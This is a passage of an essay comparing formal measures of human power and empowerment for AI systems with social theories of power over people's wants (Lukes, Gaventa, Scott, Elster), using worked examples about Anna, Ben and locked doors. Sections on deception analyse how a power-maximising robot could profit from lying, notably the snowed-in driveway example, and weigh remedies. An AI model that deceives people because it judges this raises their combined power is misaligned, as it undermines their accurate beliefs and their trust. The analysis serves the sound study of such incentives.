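People often act on their new wants by giving up options. Suppose that Ben meets Anna in the hall of the house with locking doors and talks her into loving the cellar, so that she goes left. Without him, she would have gone right and then into the study. For a patient Anna, the scores run as follows:

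| | At the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben stays away | 3/4 (hall) | 2/3 (landing) | 1/2 (study) |
| Ben persuades her | 3/4 (hall) | 1/2 (cellar) | 1/2 (cellar) |

Ben's influence changes her score for exactly one step. After that she is at a dead end either way, although she is now in a room she would not have chosen.

In other cases the effect lasts. If Ben persuades Anna to prefer tea at home and she gives away her coffee grinder, she loses an option she would otherwise have kept. But her score falls when she gives the grinder away, not when Ben persuades her, and it falls by as much as if she had done it for her own reasons. Ben's influence can also raise her score. If he talks her into studying law instead of spending her savings, she may end up with more options, even if he did it entirely for his own benefit.

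The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's robot wouldn't foresee the loss of the grinder. To predict what people will do, it assumes that their goals might change at any time and picks each person's goal at random, with every goal equally likely. Its forecast for Anna would therefore be the same before and after Ben's sales talk, and it would register the loss only once the grinder was gone.

New wants can also affect skills. After ten years of tea, Anna may have forgotten how to make decent coffee. Measures that allow for imperfect behaviour can reflect this. If she could still get tea whenever she wanted but would succeed with coffee only half the time, her individual power with $\zeta = 2$ would be $\log_2(1^2 + 0.5^2) \approx 0.32$ bits, down from 1 bit. False beliefs can lower her score in the same way, since someone who is wrong about where the coffee is will also be worse at getting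 it. In both cases, her score falls because she would do worse at getting coffee if she wanted it, regardless of whether she does want it.

### Did power ever mean anything but ability?

A defender of these measures can reply that the scores should stay the same. Turner and colleagues define power as an ability, and so does *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Anna can still order coffee after Ben's sales talk, so a score that changed would no longer measure ability. Leaving out wants also allows comparisons between very different agents. Salge and colleagues want a measure that applies equally to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium, which would be hard to achieve if one first had to establish what a bacterium wants.

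The reply is right about the formulas. They measure ability, which doesn't change when only a person's wants do. But this doesn't justify every conclusion that people might draw from the scores. The 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham lists "not disempower humans (by definition)" among the things their AI system would do. That holds for power as they define it, but the system could still exercise power over people by changing what all of them want, without reducing anyone's score. In the 2026 paper they are more careful, and expect their metrics to miss "some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power. This is one of their reasons for having the robot maximise the score only softly, favouring actions with higher scores without always taking the highest.

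The reply is also open to an objection about what ability requires. Saying that Anna is able to have coffee means that she would get it if she wanted it, and each goal in POWER and individual power stands for a conditional like this. Suppose Ben influences her so thoroughly that she will never want coffee again. The conditional is still true, but its condition will never be met. A locked door, by contrast, would leave her wanting to get through it. Anna has lost nothing unless ability also requires that she could come to want coffee. If it does, Ben has taken away an ability that the formulas don't measure.

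## Does a measure that models people's beliefs detect deception?

Ben can change what Anna does without changing what she wants, by lying to her about how to get it. The lie doesn't change POWER or empowerment, because both are calculated as if she knew the facts. A measure based on how she would actually behave can detect the lie, but only if it makes her worse at reaching goals. An AI system that maximised this measure might also have a reason to lie to people.

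### A lie about a lock

Anna is on the landing again and has to enter either the study or the kitchen. Both doors are open, but Ben tells her that the study door is locked. She believes him, so she goes into the kitchen no matter which room she wants.

Anna's POWER is still 2/3. For every reward function that favours the study, the formula uses the best available plan, which is to open the study door, even though she would never try it. Her empowerment is still 1 bit because it also doesn't depend on what she will actually do.

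The version of POWER that Turner and colleagues wrote for imperfect agents uses the plan Anna would actually follow, which is to go to the kitchen every time. She therefore collects one uniform draw, which averages 1/2. Her individual power is 0 bits, because her capability is 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study. By both measures, the lie reduces her power exactly as much as a real lock would.

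Now suppose Ben says nothing about locks but swaps the signs on the two doors. Anna then always ends up in the room she didn't choose, which has the lower reward. The smaller of two uniform draws averages 1/3, so she does worse than she would by tossing a coin or being in the cellar.

| What Ben does | POWER, best plan | POWER, Anna's own plan | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
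| Nothing | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Locks the study | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Says the study is locked | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps the signs | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | −∞ |

The infinity arises because both capabilities, and therefore their sum, are 0. Heitzig and Potham's coverage condition prevents this by requiring some goal to include the landing, where Anna already is. If we add "be on the landing" to the list, swapping the signs lowers her score from $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits to 0.

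### Control that people believe they have

Researchers usually treat empowerment as a property of places, but *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) points out that an agent can also increase its empowerment by learning how the world works. If learning adds to someone's power, deceiving them ought to reduce it.

We could look for deception by comparing the control Anna has with the control she thinks she has. *Active Inference* (2026) defines *subjective empowerment* as the channel capacity computed from an agent's own beliefs about what its actions lead to. After Ben lies about the lock, Anna's subjective empowerment is 0 bits, while her objective empowerment is 1 bit.

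After he swaps the signs, though, both are 1 bit. Anna is wrong about which door leads where but right that they lead to different rooms, and channel capacity doesn't depend on which action produces which result. The comparison therefore fails to detect the more harmful of the two deceptions. Oberman similarly criticizes empowerment because it doesn't measure what people can still attain "by their own lights". *Active Inference* suggests that the ideal measure would be a third quantity, true empowerment, which is what the agent can actually do.

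### A model of fallible people

Individual power comes closer to this because it starts from a model of behaviour. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, Anna has fixed beliefs about what other people will do, including the social norms she expects them to follow. For each goal, she uses these beliefs to estimate the value $Q(a)$ of each action $a$. Sometimes she acts out of habit. Otherwise, she chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$, where a higher $\beta$ means she more reliably picks the action she thinks is best. The robot then calculates how likely she is to reach each goal, using its own forecast of what everyone else will do instead of hers.

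This penalises options that people can't handle. Suppose that $\beta = 2$ and Anna faces a menu where each option is certain to attain a different goal. With six options, she picks the right one 60% of the time, and her individual power with $\zeta = 2$ is 1.09 bits. With twenty, she picks it 28% of the time and has 0.65 bits, hardly more than the 0.63 bits she would have with two.

A false belief about other people can lower the score too. If Ben convinces Anna that everyone in the country drives on the left when they drive on the right, she will drive on the left. If this halves her chance of reaching every destination, each term in the sum falls to a quarter of its value, and her score drops by 2 bits.

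The robot also has a reason to explain itself. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot can do either of two tasks, and Anna has two buttons. If the robot plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't say how, she presses one at random and her power is −1 bit. If it labels them, and she always presses the right one, her power is 1 bit. The model treats such labels as binding commitments, so it cannot represent a robot that labels a button falsely.

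The main 2025 model can't represent Ben's lie about the lock either. People in it can be wrong about each other, but they calculate with the robot's own transition rule, so Anna can't think that an open door is locked. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version accepts any model of how people behave given their goals. A modeller could therefore treat the landing after Ben's lie as a different state from the landing before it, and predict different behaviour there. The score would fall, but only if the modeller or the AI system correctly predicted how Anna would respond to the lie.

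The supplement to the 2025 paper has a version of the measure for people who see only part of the world. It computes Anna's capability by averaging over the states that her own observations make likely. Suppose her observations give a probability of 0.9 that the study is behind the left door, when it is behind the right one. She goes left and misses the study, but the formula still gives her a capability of 0.9 for reaching it. With honest evidence, such errors would tend to cancel out, because she would sometimes underestimate her chances as well, but a liar can prevent this.

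Other lies affect what Anna aims at. Suppose Ben tells her that coffee is bad for her and tea is healthy, when the opposite is true. She orders tea, but she could still get coffee if she wanted it, so her capability for each drink is still 1. However, if her goal is to stay healthy, she now fails. If coffee is the only healthy drink, "have coffee" and "stay healthy" are true in the same states, so they count as one goal in these models, even though Anna would now pursue them differently. The modeller can separate them by including a state that never occurs, in which she drinks tea and is healthy. With tea, coffee and health as three goals, the lie lowers her score from 1.58 bits to 1.

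### The snowed-in driveway

Heitzig and Potham warn in both versions of their paper that their robot might give people false beliefs about each other when true ones would make them less able to attain their goals. In the 2026 version, they list this among behaviours they hypothesise "without formal analysis". The supplement to the 2025 version gives a small numerical example, which I retell here as an example about snow.

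Anna and her colleague Carl share a snowed-in driveway, and each wants to get to work on time. Each can shovel or stay in. If both shovel, each has a 3/4 chance of being on time. If only one does, the shoveller has a 1/3 chance, and the one who stays in is certain to be on time. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. So each does best to stay in if the other shovels, and to shovel if the other stays in.

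The robot can decide what each of them believes about the other. To compare the results, it combines their individual powers $I_h$ into one score:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter $\xi$ (xi) controls how much weight the least powerful people get. The table uses $\xi=1$ and $\zeta=2$. The scores are negative because each person has only one possible goal and may fail to attain it.

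| What they expect | What they do | Anna's chance | Carl's chance | Combined score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect Carl alone to shovel | Carl shovels | 1 | 1/3 | −3.32 |
| Each expects the other to shovel 2 times in 5 | Each shovels 2 times in 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −3.00 |
| Each expects the other to shovel | Both stay in | 1/6 | 1/6 | −6.17 |
| Each expects the other to stay in | Both shovel | 3/4 | 3/4 | −1.83 |

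The beliefs in the first two rows are correct, and those in the last two are false. The second row isn't in the original example, but it is the best the robot can do honestly here. The robot does better by convincing each of them that the other is staying in. It would do better even without the extra weight for the least powerful, because the two chances in the last row add up to 3/2, compared with 4/3 in the first row and 1 in the second.

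Anna and Carl each shovel because they think the other won't, which makes both beliefs false. They find this out when they meet outside. If each then expects the other to shovel again the next morning, both will stay in, and their chances will drop to 1/6. The example leaves out this drop because it covers only one morning. To keep the benefit, the robot would have to find a new lie every time it snowed.

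Some false beliefs become true because people act on them. Suppose the snow is so deep that shovelling works only if both people do it. If both shovel, each is certain to be on time. Someone who shovels alone has no chance, and someone who takes the bus has a 1/2 chance. Both correctly expect the other to take the bus. The robot tells each of them that the other is about to shovel, so both do, and the combined score rises from −3 to −1. The robot's statements were false when it made them, but neither person will ever find a mistake, because the other did shovel.

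In a strict prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each of them would do better by staying in, whatever the other did. Lying about the other's plans would then not change what either chose, at least if both were rational.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that the larger total might justify the manipulation in their example. They leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase people's combined power. Anna might disagree, because the lie lowers her chance to 3/4, from 1 on an honest morning when Carl shovels alone.

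*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, defines disempowerment to include inaccurate beliefs about reality. By that definition, the lie disempowers both neighbours, even though it makes them more likely to be on time than the best honest alternative in which they share the work. In Heitzig and Potham's score, accurate beliefs count only as a means to attaining goals. More detailed modelling wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about whether knowing the truth is itself part of having power.

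### Two proposed remedies

Heitzig and Potham propose penalising the robot for the gap between what people believe others will do and what its model predicts they will do. They call the gap a Shannon divergence but don't say how heavily to weight it. One common measure of this kind, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no outcome in common. On the snowy morning, Anna is certain that Carl will stay in, but he is certain to shovel, so her gap is 1 bit, as is Carl's.

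Suppose for simplicity that the robot subtracts a weight $w$ times the total gap from the combined score. This lowers the lie's score by $2w$ bits. Without the penalty, the lie scores 1.17 bits higher than the best honest alternative, so the penalty prevents it only if $w$ is above about 0.58. A lie with a larger benefit would require a larger weight. The penalty also gives the robot a reason to correct mistakes that it didn't cause, which Heitzig and Potham intend.

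It would not help with the deep snow, where the belief matches what people do by the time they do it. It would not cover lies about locks or coffee either, because it concerns only beliefs about other people. It also depends on the robot's model being right. If the robot wrongly predicts that Carl will stay in, the penalty is smallest when Anna makes the same mistake. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour.

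Their compromise between fixed goals and goals that follow the person would make the score more sensitive to lies that matter to a particular person. If the robot is 90% sure that Anna wants the study, the lie about the lock lowers her expected capability to 0.1, as removing coffee did. Equal weights would give 0.5.

But this works only if the robot knows about the lie. Suppose it doesn't, and it assumes that people enter the room they want 95% of the time. When it sees Anna go into the kitchen, its probability that she wants the study falls from 0.9 to 0.32, and after a second visit on another day, to 0.02. If Ben then really locks the study, her expected capability falls by only 0.02. The measure therefore misses the lie, and because of the lie, it also barely registers the lock.

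Better estimates of people's goals wouldn't stop the robot from lying about the driveway either. It already knows that both neighbours want to get to work on time, and lying is the best way it has to help them.

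## How do social theorists describe power over what people want?

Social theorists were debating power over people's wants long before anyone wrote a formula for empowerment. The best-known account is in Steven Lukes's *Power* (2005), which reprints his 1974 essay *Power: A Radical View* and adds chapters in which he answers his critics and corrects himself. The essay grew out of a dispute about who governed American cities.

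### Three dimensions of power

In the 1950s, Robert Dahl studied how New Haven made decisions on matters such as urban redevelopment and party nominations. For each decision, he noted whose proposals succeeded, whose failed and who vetoed them. He considered the people with the largest share of successes the most influential. Different people won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Lukes calls the power seen in who wins open disagreements the first dimension of power.

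Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that nobody can win or lose on an issue that never comes up. They described how Baltimore's mayor and business leaders kept Black residents' demands from becoming politically threatening by setting up task forces and making certain appointments. Keeping issues off the agenda is the second dimension of power. But Bachrach and Baratz still looked for signs of conflict. If a researcher could find no grievance, open or hidden, they presumed that people agreed with the way things were. They thought it was perhaps for a philosopher to say whether that agreement was genuine.

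Lukes described a third dimension of power, arguing that people may have no grievances *because* someone has power over them. He called it "the supreme exercise of power" to give others the desires one wants them to have. People may accept their position because they can't imagine another, because they think it natural and unchangeable, or because they believe God ordained it.

Ben, who sells tea to Anna's office, could use all three. He could make sure he outvotes her whenever she asks for coffee. He could keep coffee off the order form, so that nobody votes on it. Or he could get her to want tea. The first two would lower her POWER, but changing what she wants would not.

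### Real interests and the missing conflict

In 1974, Lukes held that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. Dahl and his colleagues took people's interests to be the policies they openly favoured, and Bachrach and Baratz added their unheard grievances. For Lukes, a system that works against people can produce their wants, so their *real interests* are what they would want if they were able to make the choice. He insisted that B, not A, must identify these interests, with a fair degree of autonomy and independently of A's power, for instance by taking part in democratic decisions. He hoped this condition would stop rulers from using real interests to justify tyranny, a danger that also worried Berlin.

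Any claim that A has exercised power over B implies a *counterfactual*, a statement about what B would otherwise have done, thought or wanted. The counterfactual is easy to identify in open conflict. If Anna asks for coffee and Ben makes her have tea, we know she would have had coffee without him. But if she asks for tea, a researcher who claims that Ben shaped her choice has to show that she would otherwise have wanted something else, and how Ben prevented it.

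Lukes's main example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring cities in Indiana that had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up, without the company doing anything. When activists did raise it, executives agreed that pollution was terrible but took no position, and one activist regretted that there had never been a fight.

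Gary, unlike East Chicago, also had a strong party organisation, so comparing these two cities alone can't show which difference mattered. Crenson therefore compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

This is good evidence that a company can keep an issue off the agenda by doing nothing. It is weaker evidence that a company can shape wants, because Gary's activists plainly wanted clean air. Lukes places the study on the borderline between the second and third dimensions, and admits that its counterfactual is unusually easy to justify. Hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not being poisoned, and most would choose clean air if they could keep their jobs. But in a town with one big employer, many residents may have feared losing them.

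In other cases, it is harder to say what people would have wanted. Raymond Wolfinger pointed out that if a theory predicts that people will rebel and they don't, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and their failure to rebel doesn't show which. Lukes answers that power may be present even when nobody can show it. That is true, but it doesn't help a researcher decide between the two explanations.

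Lukes suggests looking at how people behave when power over them weakens or when they get a chance to escape it. For example, the church lost heavily when the French Revolution broke its continuous contact with believers, and Czechs reacted to the relaxation of control in 1968. In India, lower castes have often taken up Brahmin customs to rise, although the caste system's rules forbid it, and many Untouchables have converted to religions that preach equality. Lukes thinks such evidence makes it doubtful that people really agreed with the system, but he says it can never be conclusive.

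Lukes also notices a problem with counterfactuals that would affect any formula based on them. Suppose Ben and Anna's aunt each praise tea to Anna, and either of them alone would have made her want it. She would still have wanted tea without Ben, or without her aunt. If we measure influence by removing one person at a time, each scores zero, although together they changed her mind. Lukes says both have exercised power in an "operative" sense. He reserves "effective" for cases where one influencer alone makes the difference.

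### A valley owned by one company

John Gaventa applied the three dimensions to the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. According to the conference abstract *Extending Gaventa*, a multinational corporation called the American Association held most of the valley's land and coal. *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (Gaventa, 2018) returns to the question that opened his 1980 book on the valley, which was why people seemed quiet in a place of such glaring inequality, when one might expect an upheaval. He also asked under what conditions a rebellion begins.

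Gaventa's explanation is that, over time, elites won the decisions about resources, used their position to keep awkward issues off the agenda, and instilled a sense of powerlessness in everyone else. Lukes was his supervisor, so the study is an application of Lukes's theory by someone close to it, not an independent test. Seekings's *Powerlessness and politics* applies Gaventa's account to South African townships between 1973 and 1985, to explain why they seemed quiet before residents rose in protest.

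Gaventa adds to the 1974 essay by explaining how one dimension of power can produce another. He thought the miners' resignation was "not irrational", since it came from "repeated experiences of failure" and did not depend on anyone persuading them that the company deserved to win.

A little arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose that Anna starts with no idea of her chances of getting coffee, asks ten times, and fails every time. A standard rule for learning from experience, Laplace's rule of succession, puts her chance of success after $s$ successes in $n$ attempts at

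$$\frac{s+1}{n+2},$$

which here is 1/12. If asking costs her more than a twelfth of what coffee is worth to her, she will sensibly stop. But once she stops asking, she also stops learning. If Ben then loses his influence over the office, her estimate stays at 1/12, and she goes on drinking tea. Her belief was roughly right while he was in control, and it became false without anyone lying to her.

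Later events in the valley partly fit this picture. Gaventa describes two community organisations that began as small groups in places that mining interests tightly controlled. One now works across Tennessee and the other across Kentucky, on issues such as destructive mining and unfair taxes. Both grew out of activists' research documenting land ownership, so people there began to organise after learning something about their situation.

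However, this happened over forty years, during which most of the mining jobs disappeared, so it doesn't show what people would have done if the company's power had weakened and nothing else had changed. In *Power and Just Transitions*, a later book about the decline of coal, Gaventa and Schwartzman find that old forms of power remained while new ones emerged.

The valley also shows that a researcher's conclusions depend on which behaviour they look at. In 2016, Donald Trump won about 80% of the vote in the four counties it lies in, and many commentators described the whole region as conservative. Gaventa objects that looking only at presidential elections misses the local campaigns against mining companies, which were growing at the same time.

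### Contentment, resignation and pretence

In *Weapons of the Weak*, James Scott reads Gaventa's miners as people who had given up rather than people who approved of their situation. He developed this distinction in a later book, *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), by separating two versions of the theory of *false consciousness*, the Marxist term for people's failure to see their own real interests. In the "thick" version, subordinate people come to believe in the values that justify their position. In the "thin" version, they only come to believe that their position is natural and inevitable.

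Scott rejected both versions, at least for slavery, serfdom and untouchability. People in these positions bowed and flattered in front of their masters, but in the slave quarters, in taverns and at secret religious meetings, they mocked their masters and dreamed of revenge. Some of this got into their songs, jokes and folktales. Against the thin version, Scott also pointed out that slave and peasant uprisings were fairly common and almost always failed. If the rebels misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful, which is the opposite of what the thin theory predicts.

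So Anna might be ordering tea every day for any of three reasons:

| Why Anna orders tea | What she wants | What she believes | What she does if Ben loses his power |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has come to prefer it (thick) | Tea | Coffee is worse | Keeps ordering tea, perhaps for years |
| She has given up on coffee (thin) | Coffee | Nobody here will ever get coffee | Keeps ordering tea until she learns otherwise |
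| She is pretending (Scott) | Coffee | Ben would punish her for asking | Orders coffee at once |

The last column shows a problem with Lukes's advice to watch what people do when power weakens. If they change their behaviour overnight, as the Czechs did, they probably wanted the change all along and had been afraid to say so, which supports Scott. But if Ben has changed what Anna wants, she may carry on as before when he leaves, and she will look like someone he never influenced. The test is therefore much better at detecting fear than at detecting the kind of power Lukes most wanted to reveal.

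The formal measures have the most difficulty with the thick version, in which Anna prefers tea, because none of her scores changes. If she instead believes that coffee is impossible to get, her individual power falls to 0 bits, as it did when she believed Ben's lie about the locked door, provided that the model of her behaviour includes this belief. If she is afraid, her scores fall to the extent that Ben's punishment would take away other options, such as her job.

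Lukes accepts Scott's evidence but thinks it covers only some cases. The evidence comes mostly from societies that held people down by open force, and Scott himself believed that force makes people less likely to comply willingly. We should therefore expect more pretence there than in places where power is harder to see. Lukes also objects to Scott's rule of assuming, in ambiguous cases, that compliant people are acting strategically, because this assumes what Scott set out to prove. And the same person can resent some things and accept others, so evidence of private mockery doesn't rule out consent.

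Scott allowed a few exceptions. People may accept a system in which they hope to rise, or one that gives them no chance to talk privately. According to Lukes, he also conceded that Gaventa's study supports both the thick and the thin versions. I think the thin version has better evidence. The miners' history of defeats is a clear cause of their resignation, while it is hard to find a case that shows both that people sincerely approved of their own subordination and that a particular influencer caused that approval.

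### Who decides what someone's real interests are?

Lukes wanted B to decide, but we can't ask the B who chooses freely, because that B doesn't exist yet. Benton, an early critic, concluded in 1981 that an outside observer ends up making the decision, by guessing how B would feel in conditions that may never occur. It is also unclear how much of A's power we must take away before we trust B's answer, what to do if somebody else is influencing B by then, and whether B with a completely different upbringing would still be the same person. Bradshaw, the first critic to publish a reply to the 1974 essay, complained in 1976 that removing one influence after another leads to a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena", where it is hard to see how anyone could want anything.

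Colin Hay (1997) found the idea of power over what people want condescending. He wrote that it turns ordinary people into dupes and puts an academic in an ivory tower above them to point out their genuine interests.

By 2005, Lukes had given up much of the original essay and called its definition of power "entirely unsatisfactory". He now argued that power is a capacity, which someone may have without using it, and that people can also use it to help others. His original definition covered only one kind of power, *domination*. He had also written as if each person had a single set of interests, when people have many that conflict, and as if power always involved just one A and one B.

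He also separated domination from ordinary upbringing more carefully. He quoted the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that we generally come to like the food we ate as children. Taylor argued that if this counted as our culture dominating us, the word "domination" would lose its use. By this standard, Anna's parents didn't dominate her by giving her a taste for tea, unless the taste went against some other desire, purpose or interest of hers.

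Lukes largely kept his position on real interests, though. He agrees that an outsider has to judge what people's real interests are, but replies that nobody can speak of the third dimension without such a judgement, because that dimension concerns interests that people themselves don't recognise. His evidence includes women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, whose members soon stopped valuing the traditions of deference they had grown up with. He adds that this evidence is convincing only if nobody in the groups was pressuring them.

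He no longer thinks there is one correct list of interests. What counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain and on the framework they use, and they need to defend both. Real interests might be material ones in a study of class compromise, and basic human capabilities in a study of women in seclusion. This answers the charge of dogmatism, but it also means that two careful researchers could reasonably disagree about whether Ben dominates Anna. Anyone building a measure would have to choose the interests in advance, much as Pattanaik and Xu had to choose a set of reasonable preferences.

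Lukes's answer to Hay seems to me stronger. He understands false consciousness as the result of a "power to mislead", which includes censorship, disinformation and making arrangements that people could change look natural. This power only ever works in part. Susan Bordo, whom he quotes, points out that many women who diet or have cosmetic surgery understand the pressures on them very well, and go along with them because their happiness or income may depend on it. One can also believe in such a power without looking down on people. John Stuart Mill argued in 1869 that men had used education to make women submit willingly, but he also noted that more and more women could see this.

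Basing the theory on whether people are misled, rather than on their interests, also makes it easier to test. To show that Ben misled Anna about coffee, we need to know the facts about coffee and what he told her, but not what is good for her. However, this test covers only her beliefs. If Ben gives her a taste for tea without telling her anything false, we face Benton's questions again.

### Benefiting from what other people want

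Suppose Anna wants tea and Ben profits when she does. Keith Dowding warns against concluding that Ben is responsible for her wanting it. He uses the term "blame fallacy" for the assumption that if some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them from getting what they want.

Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain the argument in *Power and Luck*, building on Brian Barry's definitions. *Luck* is your chance of getting what you want if you do nothing, and *decisiveness* is how much trying would raise that chance. Suppose Ben wants to sell tea. Anna has a 90% chance of ordering it if he does nothing and a 95% chance if he tries to persuade her. For Carl, the chances are 10% and 80%. Ben is more likely to sell tea to Anna, but his decisiveness is only 0.05 with her, compared with 0.70 with Carl. His luck is 0.90 with Anna and 0.10 with Carl.

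In Barry's view, a person has more power the wider the range of other people's unfavourable preferences they could overcome. Dowding similarly defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, taken across possible worlds that differ only in what everybody else prefers. POWER does the opposite, varying the agent's own goals and keeping the rest of the world fixed.

Dowding's main example is capitalism. Owners of capital often get the policies they want without doing anything, because governments have their own electoral reasons for not moving to a socialist economy. He calls the owners "systematically lucky" because the structure of society repeatedly favours them.

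Lukes and Haglund reply that if the same people keep getting lucky, we should ask who set things up that way. Scandinavian countries are capitalist too but distribute income and welfare differently, which suggests that political choices are involved. Lukes and Haglund also argue that the powerful help shape what people take their interests to be. In the United States, for example, Republicans often presented the repeal of the estate tax as a way to help small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed and the very rich gained by far the most.

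I think each side is partly right. Barry's numbers describe Ben's position today and take the 90% as given. If Ben's company spent years promoting tea at Anna's school, some of his luck today is the result of power the company used earlier. But this has to be shown. The estate tax example shows that a campaign was misleading, but showing that it changed people's minds would take a comparison like Crenson's. In 1974 Lukes already required researchers to identify how A affected B, which rules out inferring A's power just from the fact that A benefits. Jon Elster similarly argues that rulers may benefit from their subjects' resignation, but that this doesn't explain how the subjects became resigned.

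### Influence that nobody intended

Some theorists give deliberate influence almost no role. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that people absorb their place in society, without anyone planning it, as habits of the body such as ways of walking, speaking and sitting, and that these habits make the social order seem self-evident. Lukes finds Bourdieu's descriptions illuminating but wonders whether society "inscribing" itself in bodies is more than a metaphor. He suspects that decades of feminism have changed how young women carry themselves, which would be surprising if such habits were as fixed as Bourdieu implies.

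Lukes accepts that people can exercise power without knowing it, within limits. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its scientists didn't know of the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

In the preface to a recent republication of the book, carried by Circus Bazaar, he also limits social power to agents, meaning individuals or groups. It does not belong to impersonal structures "or, for that matter, to machines or algorithms". He writes that we hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power serves their interests. He declines to say what artificial intelligence means for the theory while the technology is changing so quickly, except that it gives people who know how to use it power over people who don't. But he sides with those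 who see large AI models as a way of organising human knowledge, comparable to libraries and markets, and adds that the models lack independent moral judgement.

The formal measures apply to anything that chooses actions, so someone could calculate how far a recommendation system can change what its users want without deciding who is responsible. If Lukes is right, the power belongs to the people who run the system. By the standard he applied to the drug company, they couldn't excuse themselves by saying they had never checked what the system did to its users.

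### What a measure would need to include

To represent the third dimension of power, a measure would need several inputs that POWER, empowerment and individual power mostly lack:

- The target's wants and beliefs, as things that can change. The measure has to record them separately from behaviour, because Anna orders tea whether she is contented, resigned or afraid.
- The influencer, who may be a group, and everything that the influencer could do, including nothing.
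- The wants and beliefs that would result from each of these actions. Since power is a capacity, the measure needs the whole range of changes that Ben could bring about in Anna, as well as the one he does bring about.
- A baseline, meaning the wants and beliefs that Anna would have had without Ben, and a rule for dividing the credit when he and her aunt would each have been enough.
- The means of influence, such as false claims, schooling or repeated defeats, with evidence that it had an effect. Without this, the measure would mistake Ben's luck for power.
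- What the influencer knew or could have found out, if the score is meant to show who is responsible.
- A standard for the target's interests and a reason for choosing it, if the measure is meant to distinguish domination from an ordinary upbringing.

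## When is contentment a sign of constraint?

After years in an office that serves only tea, Anna may say she is happy with tea. Ben can then argue that he has not harmed her, since she has what she wants. In *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, Jon Elster saw this as a problem for utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most welfare. Many utilitarians measure welfare by how far people get what they want. Elster asked why wants should decide what is just if people adjust them to what is possible.

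His example is the old fable in which a hungry fox can't reach some grapes on a high vine, says they are sour, and loses interest. To a utilitarian, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he won't get them.

Suppose the fox valued the grapes at 10 before he tried to reach them, and a bird values them at 6. If someone lends the fox a ladder, he still wants them more than the bird does, and the utilitarian gives them to him. Without the ladder, his 10 drops to 0, and the utilitarian gives them to the bird. Either decision is right given what the fox wants by then, so we can't use his wants to decide whether to lend him the ladder.

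### What happened to the fox?

Elster called preferences like the fox's *adaptive* and distinguished them from several similar cases. People learn from experience what an activity has to offer. They sometimes restrict their own options to suit their wants, which he called precommitment. Some people want things because they can't have them. Others deliberately train themselves to want what they can get, as the Stoics recommended. Elster called this *character planning* and did not object to it.

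Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, divides up the possibilities more finely. He describes five changes that can follow when people can't get what they want. Applied to the fox, they look like this:

| Process | What the fox might say | Does he still want the grapes? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | It is wrong for foxes to eat grapes | Yes, but he won't act on it |
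| Resignation | What I want makes no difference | Yes |
| Hellenistic adaptation | Wanting them only made me miserable | No |
| Sour grapes | They are sour | No, because of a belief he has no evidence for |
| Worked-up dislike | Nasty things, all skin and pips | Yes, underneath |

"Hellenistic" refers to the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to keep wants one is unlikely to satisfy. The fox in the fable could stop wanting the grapes without making a mistake. His mistake is to infer that nobody would like them from the fact that he can't have them.

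The last row may explain why the change in Elster's examples often reverses quickly. If the lover or the promotion becomes available after all, people admit they wanted it all along. A fox who had eaten these grapes before and found them sour would leave them alone even if he could reach them.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, instead tests whether the person's preferences still fit together. The fox has turned against the bunch he can't reach without reconsidering what he likes in grapes generally. If he would still enjoy a ripe bunch from any other vine, his preferences are incoherent. Had he changed his preference through character planning, he would also have revised his reasons for liking grapes.

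### Hidden causes

Elster objected to adaptive preferences because they aren't autonomous, meaning roughly that they aren't the person's own. But he never found a definition of autonomy that satisfied him, so he treated it as a "mere residual", whatever remains after removing the wants that suspicious processes have produced. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that this is circular, because we can't define autonomy as the absence of adaptation and then object to adaptation for reducing autonomy.

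Colburn also finds three different accounts in Elster of what separates adaptation from character planning, and rejects them all:

- Adaptation is "purely causal", while people engineer their characters deliberately. But deliberate plans have causes too.
- Adaptation is unconscious. But so is the process that makes people want dinner or sleep, and nobody finds those wants suspicious.
- In adaptation, drives shape a person's preferences, while in character planning the person's preferences *about* their preferences do so. But these higher preferences may themselves be the problem. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagined a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes, and who wants not to have such disobedient wants because of how she was brought up. Suppressing the first want to satisfy the second hardly makes her more autonomous.

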